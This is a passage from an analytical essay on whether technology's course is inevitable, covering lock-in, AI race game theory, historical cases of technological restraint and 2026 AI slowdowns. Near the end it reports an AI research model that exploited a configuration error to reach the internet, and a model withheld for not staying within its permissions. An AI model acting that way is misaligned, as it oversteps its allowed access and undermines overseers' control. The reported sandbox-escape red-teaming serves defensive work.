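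Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, to choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer values her favourite at 100 and the other at 75. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 10 to its value for everybody.

If A leads by two adopters, a buyer who prefers B will still choose B, because A's lead is worth only 20 to her and her preference is worth 25. If A leads by three, its lead is worth 30 and she chooses A. Suppose the first five buyers prefer A, B, A, A and A. A now has four adopters and B has one. The sixth buyer prefers B, but to her B is worth 100 + 10 = 110 and A is worth 75 + 40 = 115. She chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next buyer, and nobody chooses B again.

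Economists use the term "lock-in" for a state in which one technology has gained so much from early adoption that rivals can no longer displace it. Suppose technologies A and B compete, and one locks in when it leads by three buyers. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to choose either one. Lock-in takes nine buyers on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. Even in a market of a million people, the order in which the first nine arrived could determine which technology wins.

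The market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose instead that all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Every buyer chooses A, because B stays at 4 as long as nobody adopts it. After four adoptions A is worth 14 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 16 if the first four buyers had chosen it.

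Arthur's result depends on his assumptions that returns increase, that buyers don't look ahead, and that nobody owns either technology. Without increasing returns, each buyer would take her favourite and both technologies would survive. If a company owned B in the last example, it could give away the first four copies. B would then be worth 16 to the next buyer and A only 10, so B would win.

### Keyboards and reactors

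The economic historian Paul David had already suggested a real case in 1985, the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers chose the layout in the 1870s to stop the moving parts of early typewriters from jamming. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936 and claimed that it was much faster. Hardly anybody switched, although US Navy experiments cited by David indicated that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

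Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that Dvorak's keyboard was probably not much better than QWERTY. They found that the navy study had compared its groups of typists unfairly and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists retraining on Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed. If QWERTY is about as good, its survival in the market was not a costly mistake.

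Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that typists are stuck with a bad layout for historical reasons. But it doesn't show that QWERTY was inevitable, and French typists use a different layout. If several designs are about equally good, efficiency can't determine which one becomes standard, and an early accident may. In this case the accident matters very little, because people would have typed at nearly the same speed on another layout.

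Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which cool the fuel with ordinary water. Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 paper that this design won because the US Navy chose it for submarines and paid for much of its early development. When a market for civilian power stations appeared, American manufacturers already knew how to build it. Cowan thought the design was probably inferior, but heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors were not ready to compete.

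His claim of inferiority is hard to prove, because nobody has built hundreds of gas-cooled reactors to modern standards and so nobody knows how cheap they would have become with the same experience. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, which shows that the lead was not decisive everywhere. Still, a navy that wanted compact submarine engines seems to have had a large influence on the design of the power stations that later supplied cities, though the ability to generate power from uranium did not depend on that choice.

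### The route to deep learning

Modern AI relies on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of simple computing units. Several people found its main methods separately. In Soviet Kyiv, Alexey Ivakhnenko was training networks with several layers in 1965. Between 1970 and 1986, researchers in different countries worked out versions of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how much each connection in a network contributes to its errors. In 2011, a Swiss group was already winning image-recognition contests with neural networks that ran on graphics chips. With a network called AlexNet, a Toronto group convinced most of the field a year later that deep learning worked. If the Toronto group hadn't done so, somebody else probably would have within a few years.

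The hardware depended more on luck. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, and the chips turned out to be good at the arithmetic neural networks need. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "the hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the chips that happen to exist. Without video games, cheap chips of this kind might have arrived much later, and researchers might have put more effort into methods that ran well on ordinary processors.

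Something like Arthur's increasing returns now favours the transformer, Google's neural network design. Engineers have spent years adapting chips and software to it, so a new design must compete with that work as well as with the transformer itself. Rival companies build similar models, but this is weak evidence that there is only one way to build such systems, because the companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff. They work less independently than Hall and Héroult did.

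Some evidence suggests that language models' capabilities don't depend on the transformer design. State-space models, which process text by updating a compact running summary of it, have matched transformers of similar size on some tests. Developers have also built models that combine the two designs. A different history could therefore have produced systems with similar abilities but a different architecture.

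The most important historical accident may be that today's leading models first learned to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers could instead have reached similar abilities mainly through trial and error in simulated worlds, as some laboratories once hoped to do. Such a system might do the same jobs but absorb much less of how people think and talk. It is plausible that different histories would still have led to neural networks trained with a lot of computing power, but much less plausible that they would have led to the particular systems that companies have built.

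### What another history would share

The case that different histories lead to the same result is strongest for technological capabilities. Many people look for solutions to important problems, so a discovery that one person misses can usually still be made later. This makes Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture more plausible, but the historical evidence comes mostly from technologies that somebody eventually built, because historians can't easily identify important inventions that nobody has thought of.

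The order in which technologies appear is fixed where one depends on another, but much looser elsewhere. Writing and metalworking, for example, came in different orders in different societies without anyone planning it. Governments can also change the order deliberately. Subsidies made solar power cheap sooner than the market alone would have.

Dates are less predictable than simultaneous inventions suggest. Inventors raced closely to develop the jet engine and the telephone, but according to (Roughly) Daily, a blog that quotes Potter's work, the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. A difference of ten or twenty years hardly affects a claim about the whole future of civilisation, but it matters a great deal to people who will be looking for work during that time.

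A technology's design is the feature most open to accident, especially when several designs work about equally well and each adoption of one encourages the next. The claim by Barnett and colleagues that humanity would develop its technologies "in roughly the same way" is therefore the weakest part of their broad thesis. Their forecast about jobs doesn't depend on it, since an employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper will care about the machine's cost and accuracy. People who want AI to be safe have more reason to care about its design, which is also the feature early choices are most likely to change.

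## Competition as the reason nobody can abstain

A society that knows how to build a technology can still decide not to. Barnett and colleagues think no country can abstain for long if the technology gives its rivals a large advantage. Dafoe's proposed mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, would explain why.

### How rivalry selects technologies

The mechanism resembles natural selection. Some societies adopt a new technology, while others refuse it for religious, political or commercial reasons. The adopters grow richer or fight better, and the others lose trade, territory or wars until they change their minds or fall under foreign rule. Eventually, every society that is still independent uses the technology, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

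Leaders can also adopt a technology before losing a war. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Within twenty years the Japanese government was building railways, shipyards and arsenals, because it feared a Western power would colonise the country.

The pressure to adopt a technology depends on strong rivalry, since an isolated country can refuse almost anything without penalty. The technology's advantage must also be large, or a country could make up for lacking it with more soldiers or better allies. If the advantage comes slowly, a country can wait and copy whatever works. If a close substitute exists, a country loses little by refusing the technology.

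New weapons often take time to give an army an advantage. According to a passage published by the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, no new weapon except the nuclear bomb has changed the balance of power until armies built it into new tactics. In 1940, for example, France had about as many tanks as Germany, but Germany grouped its tanks into fast divisions with radios and won in six weeks.

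The military analyst Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence budget. He thinks the United States and China are competing less over spending than over which organisations can learn to use AI. He expects armed forces to adopt it fastest in cyberwarfare, where they don't have to move troops or supplies, so a quick advantage is more plausible there.

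### What two centuries of adoption show

In *Technological Change and the International System* (*World Politics*, 2021), Milner and Solstad tested whether rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology. Governments often have reasons to block new machines, because the firms that would lose business lobby against them. They argue that foreign threats can outweigh this lobbying. When many states have similar power, a country's disputes are often with near-equals, and slightly better technology may decide who backs down. Technology matters less when a few states have most of the power, because a small country will probably lose a dispute with one of them whether or not it has railways.

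To measure how unevenly states share power, Milner and Solstad used each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If s_i is the average share of state i and there are n states, concentration is:

C = √[(Σs_i² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Four equal states would score 0. If one of the four had 70% of the resources and the others had 10% each, the score would be 0.6. The actual score stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

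They compared this score with the spread of twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the growth rate of adoption rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. This cuts the time it takes for use of a technology to double from about 16 years to about 12. The effect was about a fifth larger when they excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

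Sweden shows how this could work. Its parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Nobody had attacked Sweden, but supporters now compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

This is good evidence that rivalry affects when countries adopt technology, but much weaker evidence that nobody can abstain. Milner and Solstad chose technologies that many countries had adopted, so their sample could not include one that everybody refused. Their main analysis has 82,567 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so it contains fewer than 200 separate measurements of concentration. Countries also kept adopting technology when power was concentrated, only more slowly, which suggests they had reasons besides rivalry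 to want it.

The study's finding is also limited to adoption. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the rate at which people invented the twenty technologies. Dafoe's mechanism likewise works best once some society has the technology and others suffer from lacking it. Nobody has AGI yet, so the pressure to build it comes from what developers expect their rivals to do.

### A race between two developers

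Suppose two developers can each race towards AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

Whatever the other does, each developer does better by racing, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and critics of a pause in AI development often have something like it in mind. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, objected that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

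Now suppose that racing is dangerous. If either developer races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with −10 instead of their usual payoffs. Racing against a developer who holds back is then worth:

4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

This is less than 3 once p exceeds 1/14, or about 7%. The table gives one developer's expected payoffs with no risk and with a risk of 10%.

| This developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
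|---|---|---|
| Hold back, no risk | 3 | 1 |
| Race, no risk | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, 10% risk | 3 | −0.1 |
| Race, 10% risk | 2.6 | 0.8 |

At 10%, mutual restraint is stable, because neither developer gains by being the only one to race. But mutual racing is stable too, because a developer who holds back while the rival races still risks the disaster and also falls behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone.

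A developer who is certain that its rival will race faces the same chance of the same loss even if it holds back, so it would race whether the loss was 10 or 10 million. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, in the AGI race generally, the size of the catastrophe has no bearing on whether a developer delays. In the example, that is true only if the developer is certain that its rival will race.

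### Trust and beliefs about risk

How much hope is enough depends on the risk. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. If it does, holding back gains 14p − 1 compared with racing. If it doesn't, holding back loses 1 − p. Restraint is the better choice when:

q > (1 − p) / 13p

If the risk of disaster is 10%, a developer must be at least 69% confident that its rival will hold back before doing the same, but if the risk is 30%, 18% confidence is enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which describes a race to build AI far more capable than people as a dilemma of trust, uses similar reasoning to argue that an agreement could work even if inspectors missed some cheating. It adds that such a project would need huge data centres, which other states could easily observe. But satellite photographs can't show what the computers inside are doing, so they would reveal a new data centre more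 reliably than a breach of limits on how an existing one is used.

Restraint also requires developers to agree that the risk is high. Suppose one developer thinks the probability of disaster is 3% and another thinks it is 20%. The first will race even if it fully trusts the second to hold back, because its expected payoff is 3.58 from racing and 3 from restraint. If the second knows this, it will race too. One optimistic developer is enough to start a race, so better evidence about the danger might help more than another promise of restraint.

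The outcome also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares both possibilities for self-improving AI. If the risks add up and are large enough, racing is a bad choice even for a purely self-interested developer. If they don't add up, the same level of risk can produce a stag hunt. In the example above, if each racer independently had a probability p of causing the disaster, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did once p exceeded 1/12, or about 8%. Independent risks seem more realistic if each company might lose control of its own system than if all of them are copying the same flawed design.

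Real developers can also change course when they see what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the main analysis, when the risk is low, racing is stable and firms that start level can't sustain restraint. At intermediate risk, firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk perpetual racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

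### When every team builds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which nobody can drop out. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

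A team that wins without causing a disaster gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When another team wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the other team could win by choosing one just below 0.5, and it would prefer a nearly 50% chance of success to a certain loss. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, so that the other team would have to take no precautions at all to catch up. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4.

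The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger increases with more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that openness helps firms restrain themselves. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so a team that learns it is behind can only take more risks, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to punish a rival that speeds up. Openness is therefore likely to help where developers can respond to one another, but it may do harm at the end of a race, when they have no time to respond.

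Armstrong and colleagues also limit how bad a disaster can be, since a team with the highest enmity considers it no worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues remove this limit in a model of two states, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a state thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing can be in its own interest. In the model, a race is most likely when the states are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to catch up. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, but Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a stable pause currently looks limited.

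*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the player who is behind is the more likely source of danger. Unsafe development earned more points in every round of the game but added to a player's risk of losing everything. Two players who always developed safely could expect 59 points each, while two who never did could expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore have done better by playing safe once the risk of disaster exceeded 13%.

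### "If I do not build it, someone else will"

Barnett and colleagues say that their only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. This argument holds if someone else would do the same work about as soon and about as carefully, which is often roughly true for one engineer on a large project. For example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and the Americans tested theirs seven months later.

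A leading company is harder to replace. If it is a year ahead and stops, it may delay the most advanced AI by up to a year, though less if rivals hire its staff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the delay is valuable because safety research continues during a pause. The delay would do much less good if nobody used it to make AI safer.

Abstaining can also change how the remaining developers behave. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams leaves. Somebody still builds the AI, but each remaining team has a better chance of winning and so more reason to be careful. However, the model assumes that all the teams would have been equally careful, and the risk might rise if the most careful one left. A company can reasonably give this as a reason to stay in the race, but every company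 may believe that it is the most careful.

Even when a rival is certain to race, joining in can do harm. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer who joins raises its own payoff from 1 to 2 but cuts its rival's from 4 to 2. The gain may be a good reason for a company to join, but it doesn't show that the company's choice makes no difference to anyone else.

The belief that nobody can abstain can also be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, each developer would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, but each races because it expects the other to race. Sometimes the rival isn't racing. Rotblat and many of his colleagues began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany made no serious attempt to do so after 1942.

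## Whether societies have held back or redirected technologies

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes turned down technologies they had good reasons to want. Technological restraint means delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that some actor had an incentive to pursue. Barnett and colleagues allow for delay and regulation, so only giving up a technology permanently would contradict their position.

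English investors delayed the mechanical sawmill for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed it, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust over enemy territory. People can also redirect technology without holding anything back, by putting money and talent into an alternative, as governments did when they subsidised solar panels.

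An abandoned technology can come back. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, but their government has since drafted a law to allow it again. If Italy builds new reactors, the vote will turn out to have caused a long delay.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has a *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* that collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has studied three of these cases, and the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a rough range for the value given up in each.

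| Technology | Value forgone | Who held it back | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | They opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, politicians and regulators in some countries | They banned new plants or made them much more expensive |
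| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards | They seldom approved such trials |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from Heninger's cases, estimates that this would cost only $1–10 billion a year and that the benefits would be at least a hundred times greater. Disapproval among scientists kept most of them from studying it for about thirty years. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Campaigners have still stopped small experiments. One of their arguments is that the method hasn't been shown to be safe, though showing this would require experiments.

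We can't infer much from this case about what a government would do if it badly needed geoengineering. AI Impacts points out that the method works within months or years and that the damage from warming is not yet very severe. A government therefore loses little by waiting.

Opponents of nuclear power had more effect on the technology itself. Most technologies get cheaper as people build more of them, roughly according to a power law:

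C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

C(x) is the cost of one unit when total production has reached x, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly producers learn. If b is 0.32, every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. After five doublings, a kilowatt of capacity would cost 33% of its original cost, but if construction stopped after two doublings, the cost would stay at 64%.

AI Impacts thinks regulation and public opposition held back nuclear power. The cost of plants was falling normally until about 1970, when both began to slow construction, leaving engineers fewer chances to learn from new designs. AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules eventually made plants ten times more expensive to build. Rising interest rates in the 1970s and slower growth in electricity demand than power companies had expected probably contributed too. The restraint also varied by country, with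 France continuing to build reactors while Italy gave them up.

A challenge trial tests a vaccine faster than an ordinary trial because researchers infect the vaccinated volunteers on purpose instead of waiting to see who falls ill. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody tested a covid vaccine in this way until regulators had approved several. Ethics boards in the United States date from a 1974 law, passed after the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts suggests that such boards have a reason to be too cautious, because people blame them if a volunteer dies but not if patients die during a delay. Even so, the boards have only limited challenge trials, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

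The estimate of up to a million lives is probably too high. A month's head start in testing would have saved lives only if factories could also have made the doses sooner.

A technology can be very valuable to society without giving any particular person or company a strong incentive to pursue it. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. For example, a drug company would probably have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had come out two months later. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power goes to people who breathe cleaner air but don't pay the power company for it.

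Suppose a technology is worth $1 trillion to the world, but its developer could keep only 1%. The developer would gain $10 billion by going ahead. But if regulators would respond by closing the rest of its business, worth $50 billion, it would hold back out of self-interest. AI companies can charge for nearly every use of their models, so they probably keep a larger share of the value. The three cases therefore make restraint look easier than it is likely to be with AI.

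### A longer list of refusals

Maas has collected many more possible examples of restraint. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States never built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early national computer network. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

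Many of these technologies may not have been good enough. Maas writes that electric cars, which sold as well as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, lost ground because drivers came to see petrol engines as more masculine. But electric cars ran on heavy lead batteries that soon went flat, and from 1912 electric starters spared petrol drivers from cranking the engine by hand. The United States put millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, then dropped the idea because communications satellites did the job better. Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the shogun's government restricted guns more than it banned them, and it faced little pressure from competition because the country was peaceful and isolated.

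Maas accepts that some projects ended because people thought they were unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he adds that when a government drops a weapon because it is too dangerous, historians may later assume that it would never have worked. Unbuilt weapons are also less well remembered than those that arms control failed to stop, so his list of held-back technologies is probably too short.

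Both sides have a point, but neither set of cases can show how often restraint succeeds, because Maas looked for technologies that people gave up, and Milner and Solstad looked for technologies that many countries adopted. Estimating a success rate would require starting with all the technologies that governments and companies seriously considered, whatever happened to them afterwards.

The best evidence that societies have held back technologies comes from weapons that worked. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, after years of successful tests. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, so signing a treaty is poor evidence of restraint unless others can check compliance.

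Maas expects AI to be harder to restrain. Past technologies were easier to restrain when they took a long time to develop, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution. AI already earns money, and many companies are working on it.

### Whether restraint needs a substitute

Barnett and colleagues argue that such cases show only that people can forgo a technology when it has a close substitute or its benefits come slowly. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

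This is right about humanity as a whole but misleading about individual countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up nuclear programmes under American pressure. A defender of the claim could say that American protection gave them a substitute. South Africa had no nuclear ally, though the threats to its government were receding when it disarmed. Restraint has therefore kept most countries from acquiring a decisive weapon, but it did not prevent the weapon's invention. Similar restraint with AGI might determine who had it and how they used it, but a single developer could still create it.

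Encryption supports Barnett and colleagues' argument better. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials read private messages. Both efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Before then, the munition classification led American companies to weaken the encryption in browsers they sold abroad.

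Governments found encryption much harder to contain than nuclear weapons because anyone can copy a program, whereas a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. AI resembles both. A developer needs an enormous data centre to train a leading model, but a thief can copy the finished model like any other file. Restraint is therefore more likely to work before a company trains a model than after the company has lost control of who has copies.

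Human cloning fits their rule, since its benefits would come slowly and it became feasible only about one generation ago. But some people would probably pay for it today, as others already pay to clone their pets. The ban has so far held despite this private demand, though it may be small.

Vaccine challenge trials are harder to explain in this way. The benefit would have come within months, and no other kind of trial was as fast. Barnett and colleagues could reply, probably correctly, that no company stood to gain an overwhelming advantage. If so, restraint depends mostly on whether a technology's developer can keep the benefits. Substitutes and slow results make restraint easier because they reduce what the developer would gain. This factor also makes restraint harder for AI, whose developers expect large gains soon.

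### How solar power became a substitute

If substitutes make it easier to hold back a technology, people can try to develop them. This is one use of differential technological development, the strategy of trying to develop safer technologies before riskier ones.

The gap between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of a defence against it matters more than either date alone. Suppose the danger will arrive in ten years and the defence in twelve. Bringing the defence forward by three years would put it a year ahead of the danger, as would delaying the danger by three years. But if research on the defence also brought the danger forward by two years, the danger would still arrive first, in year eight, and the defence in year nine. Anyone who tries to steer technology in this way therefore needs to know how much the two lines of research overlap.

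Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar panels were once far too expensive to compete with coal, but their price has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in total production. Few private buyers wanted the expensive early panels, so governments in Japan, Germany and elsewhere subsidised them until they could compete.

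The subsidies made solar power cheap sooner. They also answer part of the argument about substitutes, because a substitute that doesn't exist today may exist later if somebody pays for it. But Drago overstates the change when he writes that renewables now supply close to half of all electricity. They make up roughly that share of the world's generating capacity, but they produced about a third of its electricity in 2024. The world also burned a record amount of coal that year. Solar power is a good alternative to fossil fuels, but most countries haven't yet given them up.

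Solar power was also an easy substitute for coal in one respect. Both produce the same electricity, at least while the sun shines, so a power company can switch without losing customers. A safer kind of AI would have to match the ordinary kind in both price and ability, or somebody would have to keep subsidising it.

### Whether AI can assist workers instead of replacing them

Drago wants developers to build AI that helps people do their jobs. Barnett and colleagues think systems that need no people will eventually outcompete such AI. In their room-cleaning example, an employer still has to pay for a cleaner's time even if she has better tools.

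Suppose she earns w dollars an hour, needs t hours for each room and uses tools that cost k dollars a room. A robot cleans a room for r dollars. The robot is cheaper if:

r < wt + k

A cleaner who earns $20 an hour, spends 15 minutes on each room and uses $1 worth of tools per room costs $6 a room. That is cheaper than a robot that costs $10 a room, but more expensive than one that costs $4. Better tools could reduce the time each room takes, but as long as the job needs a person, it will include a wage that a robot's owner doesn't pay.

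The argument shows what would happen if robots became cheap enough and cleaned as well as people, but not when that will happen. It also assumes that customers care only about the result. A hotel guest probably does, but the parent of a small child may want a person in the nursery even if a robot costs less.

Drago answers that harmful technologies create countermarkets, or demand for products that undo the harm. He says that the weight-loss drug Ozempic sells better because McDonald's exists, and that workers who fear for their jobs would likewise pay for AI that kept them competitive. Workers outnumber employers, so companies that sold to workers would have more customers and could improve their products faster. He proposes personal AI systems that learn from one user and serve only that user, small models that people run on their own equipment, and narrow systems that excel at one task,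 such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

Drago also thinks a few engineers could make a large difference, because so few people can advance AI. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to add a reported half billion after the researcher refused. Both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds personal AI systems, and Mechanize is recruiting engineers to automate jobs.

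Countermarkets would help only if workers could outbid their employers. A worker who earns $50,000 a year would pay far less than that to keep her job, while her employer could save nearly the whole salary by using a cheap enough machine. A personal AI assistant that learned everything she knew might also be used to train her replacement, unless she actually controlled it. Drago concedes that timing matters, because people who have already lost their jobs are less likely to buy assistive AI. If automation gets far enough ahead, something like lock-in could keep assistive AI too expensive to compete.

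Developers may also find it hard to build AI that assists people without building AI that can work autonomously. The same language model can answer an accountant's questions or do her accounts overnight. In 2025 Drago could argue that assistance was more useful because autonomous systems were still poor. By October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was designing quantum circuits and improving them with feedback from an automated evaluator, with no human input between rounds. Because a model's design will not determine how employers use it, governments that want AI to assist people will probably have to influence that use through taxes or rules about human approval.

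### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers called for restraint on themselves. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Neither the letter nor the essay obliged them to act. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of doing so together.

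OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

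OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept developing the capabilities that worried people. Bloomberg reported that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within the scope and permissions it had been given. Customers waited less than two months for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public OpenAI system to reach the company's "high" level for speeding up the development of new AI.

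Anthropic went further on 30 November, postponing pre-training of its next model, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay and that smaller experiments are continuing. In a small-scale redirection, dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. OpenAI had released its new model two weeks before the postponement, so a company can evidently accept some delay even when its main rival has just moved ahead.

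Investors did not punish Anthropic for proposing a slowdown. Its shares rose 16% that day, according to a fuller Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. That version also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who argues that a slowdown suits the companies because each new model costs much more than the last. If he is right, slowing down would take less restraint than it seems to.

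Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model took six months to develop, and nobody could start on the next until the last one was available for research, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8% and a 90-day wait by about 49%. The real effect would be smaller, because companies work on several models at once and can use older ones during the wait.

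OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and would raise them as safeguards improved. UA.News reports that OpenAI would measure intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so a common limit would be hard to apply.

The companies say they need legal backing to slow down together. A private agreement between competitors could count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, objects that Amodei's proposed rules would burden small companies far more than large ones. Eleven weeks after the September essay, there were still no new laws, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

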